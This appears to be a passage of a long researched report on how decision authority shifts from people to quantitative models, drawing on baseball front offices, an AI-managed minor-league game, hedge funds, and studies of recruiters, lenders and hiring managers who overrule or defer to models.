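The evidence from investing is less favourable to models. A systematic fund trades by rules, with little daily human intervention, while managers of a discretionary fund make each decision themselves. In *Man vs. Machine* (2017), Campbell Harvey of Duke University and three colleagues from the investment firm Man Group compared the two types among more than 9,000 hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds for wealthy and institutional investors. They classified each fund by searching its description for words that suggest systematic trading. From 1996 to 2014, the two groups performed about equally well once the researchers adjusted for risk.

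Man Group sells systematic funds, so it had an interest in showing that investors were wrong to avoid them. Even so, the study found that systematic and discretionary funds performed about equally well. Hedge funds also choose whether to report their returns to the databases that researchers use, which makes any comparison less certain.

*From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (2024), by Sean Cao, Wei Jiang and colleagues, compared human and machine judgement more directly. Its AI system, trained on company disclosures and economic data, predicted stock returns better than most professional analysts. The analysts did better where knowledge of the particular firm mattered, as with companies in financial distress or with valuable intangible assets. Combining the analysts' forecasts with the system's reduced the number of very large errors. The system was much weaker than the AI available in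 2026, so the machines' advantage may have grown.

The results may be weaker partly because a profitable trading rule attracts imitators, whose trades move prices until the profit disappears. In baseball, by contrast, a hitter who draws walks still helps his team after every club has learned to value him.

Investors also take much longer to find out who is right. Suppose a systematic fund earns one percentage point a year more than a discretionary rival on average, and the yearly gap between them has a standard deviation of 10 points. By the usual statistical standard, an investor would need about 400 years of returns to be confident that the difference was not luck. An investment firm that hands decisions to a model may therefore be right to do so, but it would need a very long time to confirm this from its own results.

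### How the practice spread

Baseball clubs were quick to copy rivals that used analytics. Ramy Elitzur of the University of Toronto built a database covering 1985 to 2013, with each club's payroll, its playoff success, its players' overall contributions and whether it used analytics to choose them. According to Rotman Insights Hub's *Why the 'Moneyball advantage' is not always a home run*, he counted only two clubs using analytics between 1997 and 2001. Three more had started by 2002, and more than three-quarters of the league used analytics by 2013. The advantage from using analytics was strongest up to 2003, the year Lewis's book came out, and had disappeared by 2008.

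The timing is consistent with rivals copying the method until it no longer gave any club an advantage. But the evidence for the early advantage comes from a handful of clubs, which may have had unusually good executives. *Moneyball And Major League Teams Pay-Performance* found that differences between individual general managers were important in explaining what clubs got for their payrolls. Sorting clubs into users and non-users also obscures how much each club relied on the method, since a club with one analyst whom nobody consults is very different from one that builds its roster around a projection.

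Staff numbers reflect some of this difference in degree. Lindbergh and Arthur (2016), in *Statheads are the best free agent bargains in baseball*, charted a rapid rise in the number of analysts. They found that the clubs that hired them had benefited, and that the approach had moved from the most frugal clubs to the richest. By January 2020, according to *What free agent signings can teach us about player evaluation* (Arthur, 2020), even the most backward front office had at least a handful of analysts, some with doctorates.

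Hoornstra (2026), in *MLB's least analytically oriented front office is a 'Moneyball' shocker*, reports that in November 2026 Zack Scott, a former general manager of the New York Mets, counted 881 in-house analysts, data scientists, engineers and people who lead them across the 30 clubs. That is an average of about 29 per club, so the departments of 50 that Sports Illustrated describes are probably either the largest ones or counted under a broader definition.

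The Athletics came last with 11. Hoornstra thinks a staff that size would probably have been baseball's largest in 2002. Beane gave up daily control in 2015. The club has since left Oakland and moved to a minor-league ballpark in West Sacramento while it builds a stadium in Las Vegas. Money is tight, though the club may buy some of its analysis from outside firms. Milwaukee, which has the smallest media market in baseball, tied for second in Scott's count and won the 2026 World Series.

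### Why a club cannot simply go back

Clubs kept paying for more analytics, even if it had stopped giving them an edge by 2008, because a club that fell behind its rivals could lose more games. Every game has one winner and one loser, so the average club wins half its games no matter how good the league's analytics become.

In an invented example, a league has two equally good clubs that play each other 162 times. If only one club has a model, it wins five more games than it otherwise would. Each cell gives our club's wins first.

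| | Rival ignores the model | Rival uses the model |
|---|---|---|
| Our club ignores the model | 81, 81 | 76, 86 |
| Our club uses the model | 86, 76 | 81, 81 |

Our club gains five wins by using the model, whether the rival ignores it (81 to 86) or uses it too (76 to 81). Our club should therefore use the model whatever the rival does, and so should the rival. Both then finish with 81 wins, as they would have without the model, but they also have to pay their analysts.

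An executive who looked only at the standings might conclude that the analysts were useless and dismiss them, and the club would then fall to 76. Elitzur's finding likewise does not show that models had stopped mattering by 2008, because once nearly every club uses a model, comparing clubs reveals very little about how much worse a club would do without one.

Elitzur describes the result as an arms race with "no way out." That is true for a single club, but the league can make a rule for all 30. In March 2026, when it stopped the Brewers from using cards on when to challenge an umpire's call, no club had to fear that a rival would keep using them. Lenders and investors often have no such shared authority, because they compete with firms under other regulators or in other countries.

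The table assumes that the model adds wins. If it didn't, a club could drop it and save the money. The table also leaves out benefits that clubs gain without taking anything from one another. Elitzur thinks analytics helped clubs match contracts more closely to what players were worth, and that benefit can remain after the competitive advantage has gone.

Lending involves more of these shared benefits, because a better model can reduce losses for every lender at once. But a lender that drops its model may suffer more than a baseball club would. Imagine 100 applicants, of whom 10 will default. Rival lenders use their models to reject 15 people, including six of the future defaulters, and all 15 then apply to the one lender that has no model. If it accepts them, 40 percent of its loans will fail, compared with about 5 percent of its rivals'. The lender's staff may judge people as well as they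 did before, but their applicants are now riskier.

### Copying to look respectable

Organizations also copy one another for reasons that have little to do with results. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three reasons why organizations in the same field become so alike. Outside bodies may demand a practice. Organizations that are unsure what works may imitate those that seem successful. Professionals who trained in the same places and move between employers tend to bring the same methods. A practice can spread in these ways because it makes an organization look competent, even if it doesn't improve performance.

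Both explanations predict that most clubs will end up with analysts, so the number of analysts doesn't help decide between them. Changes in clubs' decisions are better evidence. A club that only wants to look modern can hire analysts and leave their binders unopened, as some did in Lindbergh's day. Hiring analysts helps a club compete only if it picks different players as a result. The change in hitters' pay in 2004 therefore favours the competitive explanation, because clubs were spending money differently, although the doubts about that result apply here too.

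Another test is how clubs that hold out against models perform. *Major League Baseball and Machine Learning*, a 2018 Harvard student essay, gives the example of the San Francisco Giants, who won three World Series between 2010 and 2014 and had a reputation for preferring traditional scouting. From the middle of the 2016 season they had the fourth-worst record in baseball, despite the third-highest payroll in 2018. But they also had the second-oldest roster, and a single club's decline can have many causes. The Athletics are no better a test, because a club that cannot afford analysts cannot afford many good players either. A convincing test would need clubs that gave up their models for reasons unrelated to how good the clubs were.

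The Houston Astros' case shows both motives. The club cut its scouting staff from 52 to 18 between 2016 and 2019 and relied instead on high-speed video, data and a small group of office-based analysts. It also won often. In the winter of 2018–19, rival clubs competed to hire the Astros' staff, which is how DiMaggio and Powell would expect methods to spread. Yet no other club had quite copied the cuts. One former Astros scout told The Ringer that many were waiting to see how the experiment turned out, which suggests that they cared about results as well as appearances.

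Appearances probably matter most where results come slowly. A manager can see within an inning whether a pitching change worked. Kiley McDaniel, an analyst who has worked for four clubs, said it takes at least four or five years to grade a scout's reports on young players, and by then the scout may have been promoted or fired. In the meantime, it helps the scout to have a number to point to. In 2018, Law said, no scout hesitated to give Carter Stewart's curveball a 70, because its spin rate was among the highest ever recorded for an amateur pitcher. Nobody would later ask a scout to justify that grade. The spin rate was good evidence about the pitch and also good protection for the scouts, and an outsider would find it almost impossible to tell which mattered more to them.

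### More scouts, with less say

For years, the number of scouts rose along with the number of analysts, so models were not simply replacing people. Lindbergh and Arthur found that the typical club added about 10 scouts between 2009 and 2016. An update in The Ringer found about three more per club by 2019, which put the average 32 percent above its level a decade earlier. Arizona went from 41 scouts to 75. Houston was the major exception to this growth.

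The growth came about because clubs wanted every kind of information they could get and were looking for players in more countries. But almost all had stopped sending scouts to watch their next opponents in person, and used video and statistics instead.

The growth then stopped. The Conversation's *For over a century, baseball's scouts have been the backbone* gives Baseball America's counts of 1,909 scouts at the start of the 2019 season and 1,756 in 2021, a drop of 8 percent. The Los Angeles Angels and Seattle Mariners each cut 23, and the Chicago Cubs cut 20. Most of those who lost their jobs were older and better paid, and in June 2023, 17 former scouts sued Major League Baseball for age discrimination. Models were only one possible cause. The pandemic had cost clubs a lot of money, and the league had shortened the annual draft of amateur players, so there were fewer prospects worth watching.

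The two main accounts of the winter of 2024–25 seem to conflict. In February, Arthur (2025) reported in *New Front Office Data Shows Teams Are Keeping Scouts* that clubs were keeping their scouts while also hiring for other roles. Sportico, discussing his counts from clubs' media guides, concluded that analysts had not crowded scouts out, and that scouts now concentrated on qualities that are hard for computers to detect, such as work ethic. But Baseball America (2025) described the same winter as more brutal than many scouts could remember. At least three large-market clubs had cut back on crosscheckers, the senior scouts who give a second opinion on the most important prospects.

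Both accounts could be right. A club that replaces an experienced crosschecker with a younger scout on a lower salary has as many scouts as before. Several of the 27 scouts in Baseball America's anonymous survey complained of this, saying that clubs increasingly treated the job as low-level information gathering. The survey was small and drew mostly on scouts of amateur players, who had reasons to be unhappy. Eighteen of the 27 had little confidence in the future of scouting, but 22 thought their own club valued their reports at least reasonably well.

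The survey also shows that clubs give their scouts very different amounts of authority, so the number of scouts a club employs reveals little about who makes its decisions. One scout said his club's draft order came solely from the model, whatever order the scouts preferred. Another said his reports affected the model in only three areas. At other clubs, area scouts, who cover a particular region, said they still drove decisions, and one described a process in which staff could change the model's ranking for reasons the model could not calculate.

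It is also unclear which approach wins. Of the 26 scouts who answered the question, 21 named the Los Angeles Dodgers among the most scout-friendly clubs, and the Dodgers had just won the 2024 World Series. Twelve named the Brewers among the least scout-friendly, and the Brewers won the World Series two years later. A single championship depends a lot on luck, but these results give other clubs no obvious reason to settle on one approach. They are also consistent with FanGraphs' argument that good scouting can still be an advantage.

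The form in which clubs want a scout's opinion has changed more widely. One respondent said of his employer, "They want the grades for the model, not the words."

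## How game decisions moved from the manager to the front office

Models changed what clubs wanted first from scouts and then from managers. Changing the manager's role was more delicate because he makes decisions in front of a crowd and his players have to believe he is in charge.

Sandy Alderson, who ran the Oakland Athletics before Billy Beane, thought it absurd to "leave the fate of the organization to a middle manager." But according to The Ringer, Alderson, a former Marine with no background in baseball, felt he lacked the credibility to impose his ideas. Beane had played in the major leagues and was at ease in the clubhouse, and a new player soon realized that Beane "ran the whole show." Both executives outranked the manager, so Beane's greater control probably had more to do with his standing than with his use of statistics.

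### From reports to instructions

Most clubs moved into the dugout more gradually, one kind of decision at a time.

At first, analysts gave the manager reports with statistics on the other team before a game. He could use or ignore them, so he still made the decisions. The binders that Lindbergh remembers sitting unseen in the dugout were reports of this kind. They became harder to ignore once clubs held meetings about them. Joe Maddon, who managed the Los Angeles Angels from 2020 to 2022, disliked long pre-game sessions full of data. According to EssentiallySports, he thought players needed "nuggets" and that "dissertations" made them play slower.

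Positioning cards went further. These are small sheets that fielders carry in their caps or pockets, showing where to stand for each opposing hitter. Analysts prepare them from records of where each hitter's batted balls have landed. They can do this hours ahead because fielders take their positions before the pitch. The card goes straight to the player, which leaves less for a coach to do. Maddon tells of an infield coach who wanted to adjust the positioning and was told, "Just play the dots." The card was more than a default for that coach, since he needed permission to depart from it and did not get it.

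The most visible result was the defensive shift, in which a team puts three infielders on the side of second base where the batter usually hits the ball.

Analysts usually recommend lineups and relief pitchers, and the manager chooses. The Angels gave their manager, Joe Maddon, less choice over relievers. Alex Tamin, a club executive, had a 30-day matrix that set out how often each pitcher should work and how much rest he needed. Maddon calls it "insulting" in a passage from his memoir that Twins Daily reproduces. He could still choose among the available pitchers, but someone else had largely decided who was available.

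The last step was to plan how long the starting pitcher would stay in. Before the game, some clubs use a model to decide roughly how many hitters he should face, and the manager takes the pitcher out at that point unless he sees a good reason to leave him in.

League-wide behaviour changed a great deal over these years:

| | Earlier season | Later season |
|---|---|---|
| Turns at bat against a shifted infield | 14% (2016) | 34% (2022) |
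| Sacrifice bunts | about 1,600 (2003) | about 780 (2019) |
| Average innings per start | 5.9 (2003) | 5.2 (2019) |

The shift figures end in 2022 because the league restricted shifts the following year. The bunt figures end in 2019 because pitchers, who bunted often, did not bat in 2020 and stopped batting permanently in 2022. The fall in innings per start slightly overstates how much sooner clubs removed ordinary starters, because from 2018 some clubs began games with an "opener," a relief pitcher who leaves after an inning or two.

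These figures on what teams did don't show who made the decisions. A manager who stopped bunting after reading a run expectancy table gave up no authority. The defensive shift is better evidence of a transfer of authority, because it depended on maps of batted balls that a coach could not have made himself.

### Do pitchers hit a wall?

Clubs took starting pitchers out earlier because a pitcher does worse, on average, each time he faces the same hitters in a game. Nine hitters bat in a fixed order, so a starter who lasts long enough faces each of them a second and then a third time.

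Analysts often measure hitting with weighted on-base average, which gives every result a value in proportion to the runs it tends to produce. In 2019 an out was worth nothing, a walk 0.69, a single 0.87 and a home run 1.94. Analysts multiply the average by 1,000 and call the units points, so a typical hitter has about 315 points.

Brill, Deshpande and Wyner (2022), in *A Bayesian analysis of the time through the order penalty in baseball*, estimated that hitters gain about 13 points from the first time through the order to the second and about 13 more from the second to the third. Plausible values for each gain ranged from roughly 6 or 8 points to 19. A 13-point gain equals turning one out into a single every 67 turns at bat. By comparison, the gap between a good starter and a poor one was about 45 points.

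The effect is therefore real but modest, and its cause is disputed. Tom Tango and his co-authors, who first measured it in 2007, put it at 8 or 9 points each time. They attributed it to hitters learning a pitcher's habits, and said he hits "a wall after 10 or 11 batters." Mitchel Lichtman, one of the co-authors, later said that the cause was not fatigue.

Brill and colleagues object that averages for each time through the order cannot distinguish a steady decline from a sudden one. If a pitcher got 1.5 points worse with every hitter he faced, his average would rise by 13.5 points each time through, even though nothing special happened when the leadoff man returned. The average would rise by the same amount from the first time through to the second for a pitcher who was equally effective against each of the first nine hitters and then suddenly got 13.5 points worse.

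To separate the two, they fitted a model to each season from 2012 to 2019 that allowed for both a steady decline and a sudden jump at the 10th and 19th hitters. The model adjusted for the quality and handedness of the hitter and pitcher, and for home-field advantage. They found a steady decline and little evidence of jumps, and concluded that managers should stop treating the start of the third time through the order as a special cut-off.

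A steady decline could come from pitchers tiring or from hitters learning a little from every pitch they watch from the dugout, so this evidence does not establish the cause. Pitchers also change their mix of pitches as a game goes on. Managers tend to remove pitchers who are struggling, so those who last into a third time through the batting order were probably pitching well that day, and the true decline may be steeper than the estimate.

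Whether starting pitchers decline suddenly or gradually also affects how much is left to the manager. If the decline is sudden, a club can give him a simple rule, such as removing the starter before the 19th hitter, and easily check whether he followed it. If it is gradual, there is no clear cutoff, so someone still has to judge during each game when the starter has become worse than his replacement would be.

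### Why Snell came out

In Game 6 of the 2020 World Series, Tampa Bay manager Kevin Cash removed pitcher Blake Snell after he had faced 18 hitters. Tampa Bay led 1–0, with one out and a runner on first. The next hitter was Mookie Betts, whom Snell had struck out twice.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reported that the analytics supported replacing Snell because the top of the Dodgers' order was due to face him for a third time. If pitchers get abruptly worse at that point, Snell had just reached it. If they decline steadily, Mookie Betts was only about a point and a half more dangerous as the 19th hitter than he would have been as the 18th, and the danger came mainly from his own ability.

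The more important comparison was between Snell and the reliever, Nick Anderson, who had thrown six pitches when the Dodgers went ahead. According to theScore's *Cash defends decision to pull Snell* (2020), Anderson had an extraordinarily low earned run average of 0.55 in the regular season, but over just 16⅓ innings. He had then allowed six earned runs in seven innings across the previous round and the World Series. Both samples are too small to support a firm conclusion. A club that trusted the longer record would still have had reason to prefer Anderson, while one that thought he was worn out would have kept Snell in.

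Cash presented the decision as his own. "I didn't want Mookie seeing Blake a third time," he said, according to TribLive. He also told reporters, "Personally, I felt Blake had done his job and then some," according to theScore. He defended the reasoning and said he would trust Anderson again.

There is no sign that the front office ordered the change, and it didn't need to. In the previous round, Cash had taken Snell out in the fifth inning of a game when Snell had not allowed a run, according to theScore's *Rays' Snell calls quick hook in Game 6 'frustrating'* (2020). Even Snell, who badly wanted to stay in, said he understood the argument about the third time through the batting order. Cash had formal authority over the decision, and he used it to do what his club normally did. One game cannot show whether he could have kept departing from that approach without losing his job.

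The public still blamed the manager. Noah Syndergaard, then a pitcher for the New York Mets, asked, "So who gets to pull the manager?" But fans were angry about pitching changes long before front offices had models. Callers to Philadelphia talk radio spent weeks attacking Phillies manager Jim Fregosi for removing Roger Mason from a 1993 World Series game just before that year's batting champion came up.

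### Choosing a manager who agrees

A club can avoid most arguments with its manager by hiring one who already shares its views. The Red Sox did something like this when they replaced Grady Little with Terry Francona.

Baseball Prospectus (2012) argued for going further. It asked seven front-office sources to compare two managers who were equally good with people, one who made average tactical decisions and one who followed the best analyst's recommendations on tactics such as bunts, pitching changes and pinch-hitters. Their estimates of the second manager's advantage ranged from one or two extra wins a season to between five and ten, and averaged about three. These were guesses from people with an interest in the answer, but adding three wins by signing players would be very expensive.

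The article proposed several ways to get those wins. A club could hire an open-minded manager, send tactical advice through the bench coach, who sits beside the manager, or appoint a manager who agreed not to go against the statistics. The article also noted that if players found out about this last arrangement, they might lose respect for the manager, which would make him worse at the parts of the job that only he could do. A reader added that good coaches might prefer to work for clubs that gave them more freedom.

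In November 2011, the Chicago Cubs were looking for a manager. Sandy Alomar Jr., one of the candidates, told reporters that statistics were useful but that "we cannot just depend on stats alone." Dale Sveum, who got the job, said that statistics and matchups were "helping us win a lot of ballgames." Baseball Prospectus thought that Sveum's willingness to use data probably had a lot to do with his hiring. That is plausible, though a club has many reasons for preferring one candidate, and Alomar had not rejected statistics.

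A front office changes game decisions when it hires a manager who agrees with its model. The new manager has the same formal authority as the old one but seldom uses it to override the model.

### Maddon and the Angels

Baseball Prospectus recommended Joe Maddon, then Tampa Bay's manager, as a model for other managers. He could connect with players and was open-minded enough "to practice what the front office preaches." The Cubs hired him three years after they chose Sveum, and in 2016 he led them to their first championship in 108 years. By 2022 he was one of the best-known critics of front-office control.

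Maddon's main story concerns a game against the Rays on May 9, 2022. The Angels had just scored five runs to go ahead 11–3. In the dugout, the head athletic trainer told Maddon that the general manager, Perry Minasian, had called down to say Maddon should take out Mike Trout, the club's biggest star. According to the book passage in Sports Illustrated's *Angels Fans React to Joe Maddon's Comments on GM*, Trout had complained of a sore groin earlier in the day but had since told Maddon he was fine. Maddon felt Minasian had broken one of the game's basic rules by giving an order during play.

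The Angels fired Maddon on June 7, after 12 straight losses. Field Level Media reported that he later said he did not want to return as a "middle manager." Alderson had used the same term when he complained that managers had too much power.

This is Maddon's version, and the club had a reasonable case. With an eight-run lead, the Angels had little to gain from keeping a star with a recent groin complaint in the game, and an injury would have hurt them badly. The matrix can also be defended, because a manager who is desperate to win tonight may overwork a reliever and leave the club without him for months. Even the memoir, which Maddon wrote with the journalist Tom Verducci, describes the methods Minasian and Tamin were using as mainstream by then. Others in the game saw less of a conflict, including Yankees manager Aaron Boone, who thought clubs that did not use all the available information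 were "missing the boat."

The results also don't show who was right. The club had not had a winning season since 2015, long before this dispute, according to ESPN's *Los Angeles Angels fire Joe Maddon; Phil Nevin named interim manager*. During the losing streak, Trout batted .114 and several other hitters were hurt. But the Angels never got back above .500 that season after firing Maddon, according to Sports Illustrated's *Joe Maddon Says Angels GM Told Him to Pull Mike Trout Mid-Game* (2022).

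Minasian was worried about an injury and could reach the dugout, so he did not need a model to make the call about Trout. Maddon's complaint about "the front office's game" therefore covers two things: coaches having to follow the data, and executives taking decisions that used to belong to the manager. Models encourage the second by giving executives a reason to think they know better, but executives can also intervene without a model.

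### A game run from a tablet

The Oakland Ballers went further on September 6, 2025, when their manager, Aaron Miles, took his tactical decisions from an AI system on a tablet for one home game against the Great Falls Voyagers. The Ballers play in the Pioneer League, which is independent of the major-league clubs' minor-league systems. They had already secured the top seed for the playoffs, so they had little to lose.

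The system chose the lineup, pitching changes, pinch-hitters and fielding positions, according to Ministry of Sport's *Oakland Ballers to Make History with AI-Managed Baseball Game*. Its choices were the default, but Miles could change the lineup if a player was hurt or needed rest. The starting pitcher was already set, and a human coach told runners whether to try for home. Distillery, the software company that built the system, therefore overstated the system's role when it advertised that the system had made "every gametime decision."

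Ynetnews' *From moneyball to machineball* reports that Oakland led 2–0 in the eighth inning when the system called for a new pitcher. The Voyagers tied the score and the crowd booed. The system then sent in a player from the bench, and Oakland won 3–2. "I would have made those same moves," Miles said. If so, the system changed very little that night, and a single game could not have shown whether it made better decisions than he did.

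The system made mistakes that anyone who had spent a few minutes in the clubhouse would have caught. It could not know that the starting catcher had woken up with a headache. When Miles experimented with AI earlier in the season, it once gave him the previous year's roster, he told the Associated Press in a story carried by This Is Tucson.

Miles joked beforehand that players he left out could blame the computer, but people had put it in charge. The club's owners decided to run the experiment, Distillery's engineers chose the system's data, and Miles agreed to follow its instructions for one game. The club's co-founder, Paul Freedman, also imagined an app that would show fans which of the manager's decisions had gone "against the grain." Miles would then make the decisions again, but everyone could see each time he departed from the model.

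Major-league clubs soon used dugout tablets for similar advice. ABC13's *MLB restricts using dugout iPads for AI-assisted in-game strategy* (2026) reported that the league had blocked the custom software that provided it.

### The people who could read the models

In these cases, authority passed to the people who owned the models and knew how to read them, not to the software alone. The change in who became a general manager also supports this. In the second half of the twentieth century, about 27 percent of general managers had played in the major leagues. From 2006 to 2023, former major leaguers were roughly a third as common, by The Ringer's count, and in 2018 only two ran a club's baseball operations. Owners had started to look for people who could do what Beane's analysts did.

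By 2024 the number of former players running clubs had doubled to four. Most of the new executives had finished playing recently enough to have learned the statistics during their careers. One of them, Chris Young, had just won the World Series with the Texas Rangers. Clubs valued playing experience again when it came with an understanding of the models, though it does not seem to have affected results much. Since 1950, clubs run by former major leaguers have won about one game fewer per season than clubs run by people who never played professionally, a gap too small to mean much.

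The previous generation of players had been at a disadvantage they were barely aware of. Gabe Kapler, who played from 1998 to 2010 and later became a manager and an executive, said of his career, "I don't think anybody had any clue how we were being valued."

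## Why people who may overrule a model stop doing so

A baseball club can hire a manager who agrees with its model. But many people who were in their jobs before a model arrived now seldom overrule it, even though they still have every right to. Some have probably come to think the model is right. Others may have stopped asking whether it is, because forming their own opinion takes work, and that work is less worthwhile when the model is good.

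### When research stops paying

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, analyzed this mathematically by adapting Aghion and Tirole's theory. In the original theory, a superior had to spend her own time studying the options, but in the adaptation a quantitative model evaluates them without taking up more of her time.

Suppose an employer relies on a worker to choose among several options. The employer's favourite is worth *B* to her and *βb* to the worker. The worker's favourite is worth *b* to him and *αB* to her. The numbers *α* and *β* lie between 0 and 1 and measure how far their interests agree. When both are 1, each is just as happy with the other's favourite. Some of the remaining options are so bad that a worker who knows nothing about the options does nothing, which is worth zero to both.

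The worker has probability *e* of learning what the options are worth. He chooses how hard to try, and the effort required, *g(e)*, rises more and more steeply as *e* increases. The model identifies the employer's favourite option with probability *E* and otherwise recommends nothing.

Say the worker holds the right to decide. If his research succeeds, he picks his own favourite and gets *b*. If it fails, he accepts the model's recommendation when there is one, which is worth *Eβb* to him on average. Successful research therefore gains him *b* − *Eβb*, and he keeps trying harder until a little more effort would cost as much as it brings in:

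(1 − *Eβ*)*b* = *g′*(*e*)

Here *g′*(*e*) is the cost of that last bit of effort. If the model holds the right to decide instead, the worker's research matters only when the model finds nothing, which happens with probability 1 − *E*:

(1 − *E*)*b* = *g′*(*e*)

The left side of the first equation is at least as large as that of the second, so people work at least as hard when they have the right to decide. But in both cases, effort falls as the model improves.

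To see how much this can matter, suppose *b* and *B* equal 1 and the cost of effort is *e*²/2. *α* and *β* equal 0.9, so the two have very similar interests. The worker keeps the right to decide throughout. The first equation then becomes *e* = 1 − 0.9*E*.

| Chance that the model finds the employer's favourite (*E*) | Worker's effort (*e*), and cases he settles | Cases the model settles | Cases nobody settles | Employer's average payoff |
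|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 1.00 (100%) | 0% | 0% | 0.90 |
| 0.30 | 0.73 (73%) | 8% | 19% | 0.74 |
| 0.80 | 0.28 (28%) | 58% | 14% | 0.83 |
| 0.95 | 0.15 (15%) | 81% | 4% | 0.94 |

When *E* is 0.8, a worker who does no research still gets 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 on average, so research can add only 0.28. He puts in an effort of 0.28, and the model settles 80 percent of the remaining 72 percent of cases, or about 58 percent overall.

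In this theory, a worker whose research succeeds always prefers a different option from the one the model recommends, so he overrules it. He overrules 73 percent of the recommendations from the weakest model and 15 percent of those from the strongest. With the strongest model, he still has the formal authority to overrule and has not been persuaded that the recommendations are right, but he has lost most of his real authority.

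A model can leave the employer worse off. Without one, the worker researches every case and the employer's payoff is 0.9. A model that finds her favourite option 30 percent of the time reduces this to 0.74, because the worker's reduced effort loses her more than the model adds. Even a model that succeeds 80 percent of the time leaves her worse off than having none. She gains only when the model's success rate, *E*, is above 0.9.

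She would also gain very little from formally giving the decision to the model, less than 0.01 in payoff in the three cases with a model. This may be partly why organizations so rarely make the transfer official.

In the theory, a firm can keep people alert by making the model worse than it could be. It can also choose a biased model whose recommendations the worker particularly dislikes, which gives him a reason to do his own research. In an interview with Miller (2020), Athey said a firm might sometimes leave people in charge even if the AI would decide better, because authority "motivates them to pay attention."

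The result about middling models depends on some strong assumptions. The worker's effort must respond sharply to the model's quality, and the worker's interests can't be very different from the employer's. Otherwise, a better model is always better for the employer. The example also assumes that the worker knows exactly how good the model is and that any recommendation it makes is right for the employer. Real models often make confident recommendations that are wrong, so a worker who has stopped checking does more harm than the example suggests.

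Gans (2025), in *AI as Strategist*, argues that an adviser at the top of a company needs less formal control the more credible it is, because people follow its advice anyway. AI would then need formal authority least in the fields where its analysis is strongest. Gans calls the paper a thought experiment, and it offers no data.

### Recruiters with a good model and a bad one

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters. Each spent about an hour reviewing 44 job applications and deciding whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so each application had a right answer. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

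Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work either without help or with one of three models. One model was right about 75 percent of the time, another about 85 percent, and the third almost always. The recruiters knew which model they had. The first 12 applications were practice, and the remaining 32 counted.

| Model | How often recruiters followed it | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
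|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Nearly perfect | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75 percent model spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85 percent model. The difference is large and statistically clear, and it fits the theory. But both groups opened about the same number of sections of each application, so the slower group may have spent the extra time thinking, or puzzling over a recommendation they did not trust.

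The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. The one-point advantage for recruiters with the worse model could easily be due to chance. The advantage was clearer, though still borderline, on a second measure that also accounted for their confidence in each decision.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same figures. If the recruiters with the 85 percent model had accepted every recommendation, they would have been right 85 percent of the time instead of 74. They overruled it too often, and the employer would have done better without them. Collins also doubts that the result would replicate, partly because the instructions for the two models differed slightly in wording as well as in the accuracy figures they gave.

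Collins is right about this task, in which the recruiters had no information that the model lacked. But the experiment suggests that people examine cases less closely when they believe a model is good, which would matter more in a job where they sometimes have information that it lacks.

### Committees that worked harder

Models do not always make people work less carefully. *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) reports a trial with BancaMia, a Colombian bank that lends to very small businesses. Its customers have no audited accounts, so a loan officer might estimate a restaurant's sales by counting the tables served at lunch and multiplying by the price of a meal. A committee that includes the loan officer and the branch manager then decides on the loan. If it can't decide, it refers the application to a regional manager or sends the loan officer back for more information,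 and both are expensive.

For four months, at eight branches, a random draw determined whether the committee would see a credit score for each application. Committees failed to decide 11 percent of the time without a score, and seeing one lowered that rate by 4.6 percentage points. With a score, they also spent 16 percent longer on each application, and the extra time went mainly to the difficult ones.

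In some cases, the committee had to make a provisional decision immediately before seeing the score. These decisions already showed about three-quarters of the improvement, and committees almost never changed them after seeing the score. Knowing that a score was coming seems to have made committees use what they already knew.

The difference from Athey and colleagues' theory probably comes from where the model gets its information. In the theory, the model replaces the worker's own research. BancaMia's score was calculated entirely from facts and ratings that the loan officer had gathered, so there could be no score until she had done the work. The score also gave the committee's members a standard for judging one another. Their bonuses did not depend on the score, so Paravisini and Schoar suspect that concern for reputation played a part, though they could not identify the exact motive.

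The score also moved authority down the hierarchy. Committees referred 48 percent fewer applications to regional managers, so the people closest to the borrower settled more cases themselves. This contrasts with the usual expectation, supported by Stein's theory, that hard information moves decisions towards headquarters. But because the trial was short and the score was new, the trial cannot show whether committees would still deliberate so carefully after ten years of scores that were usually right.

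### Whether the overrides were any good

A decline in overriding is a loss only if people were overruling the model for good reasons. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced a test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers could hire whom they liked, and the study counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone over a better-rated applicant.

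Managers often made exceptions, averaging 22 percent of the maximum possible across about 3,700 groups of applicants. An increase of one standard deviation in a manager's exception rate was associated with that manager's hires staying 6 to 7 percent less time in the job. This mattered to the firms because they had paid to train the workers, half of whom left within 99 days.

Some of the applicants whom managers passed over were hired a month or more later, which allowed a more direct comparison. Green applicants who had been passed over for a red one stayed about 14 percent longer than the red one did. At the firms that measured output, the study found no sign that exceptions made workers more productive, which might have justified the shorter stays.

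The study was observational, and the researchers could not see job offers. A manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green one had turned the job down would wrongly appear to have made an exception. The result held when the researchers looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, so turned-down offers are less likely to explain it. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken.

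The randomized car-lending experiment in *Rise of the Machines* provides stronger evidence in the same direction. Loans that an algorithm underwrote earned 10.2 percent more profit and had 6.8 percent lower default rates than loans that people underwrote. People matched the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but did worse on risky and complex ones, which counts against the common argument that people should handle the hard cases. The gap was also wider where underwriters were more likely to have interests that conflicted with the lender's.

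People did better in *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019), which studied 428 suppliers that sold to business customers on credit. The suppliers all used an online platform whose model recommended how much credit to give each customer. In December 2018, half of them received an on-screen slider that let them raise or lower the recommended amount.

The suppliers had never been bound to follow the model's recommendation, though some needed a superior's approval to depart far from it. After the slider was added, the gap between what the model recommended and what they lent grew 18 percent more than it did for suppliers without the slider. Over the next two months, their late payments also fell by 13 percent more. Whether people regularly overrule a model or never do may therefore sometimes depend on how easy the software makes it.

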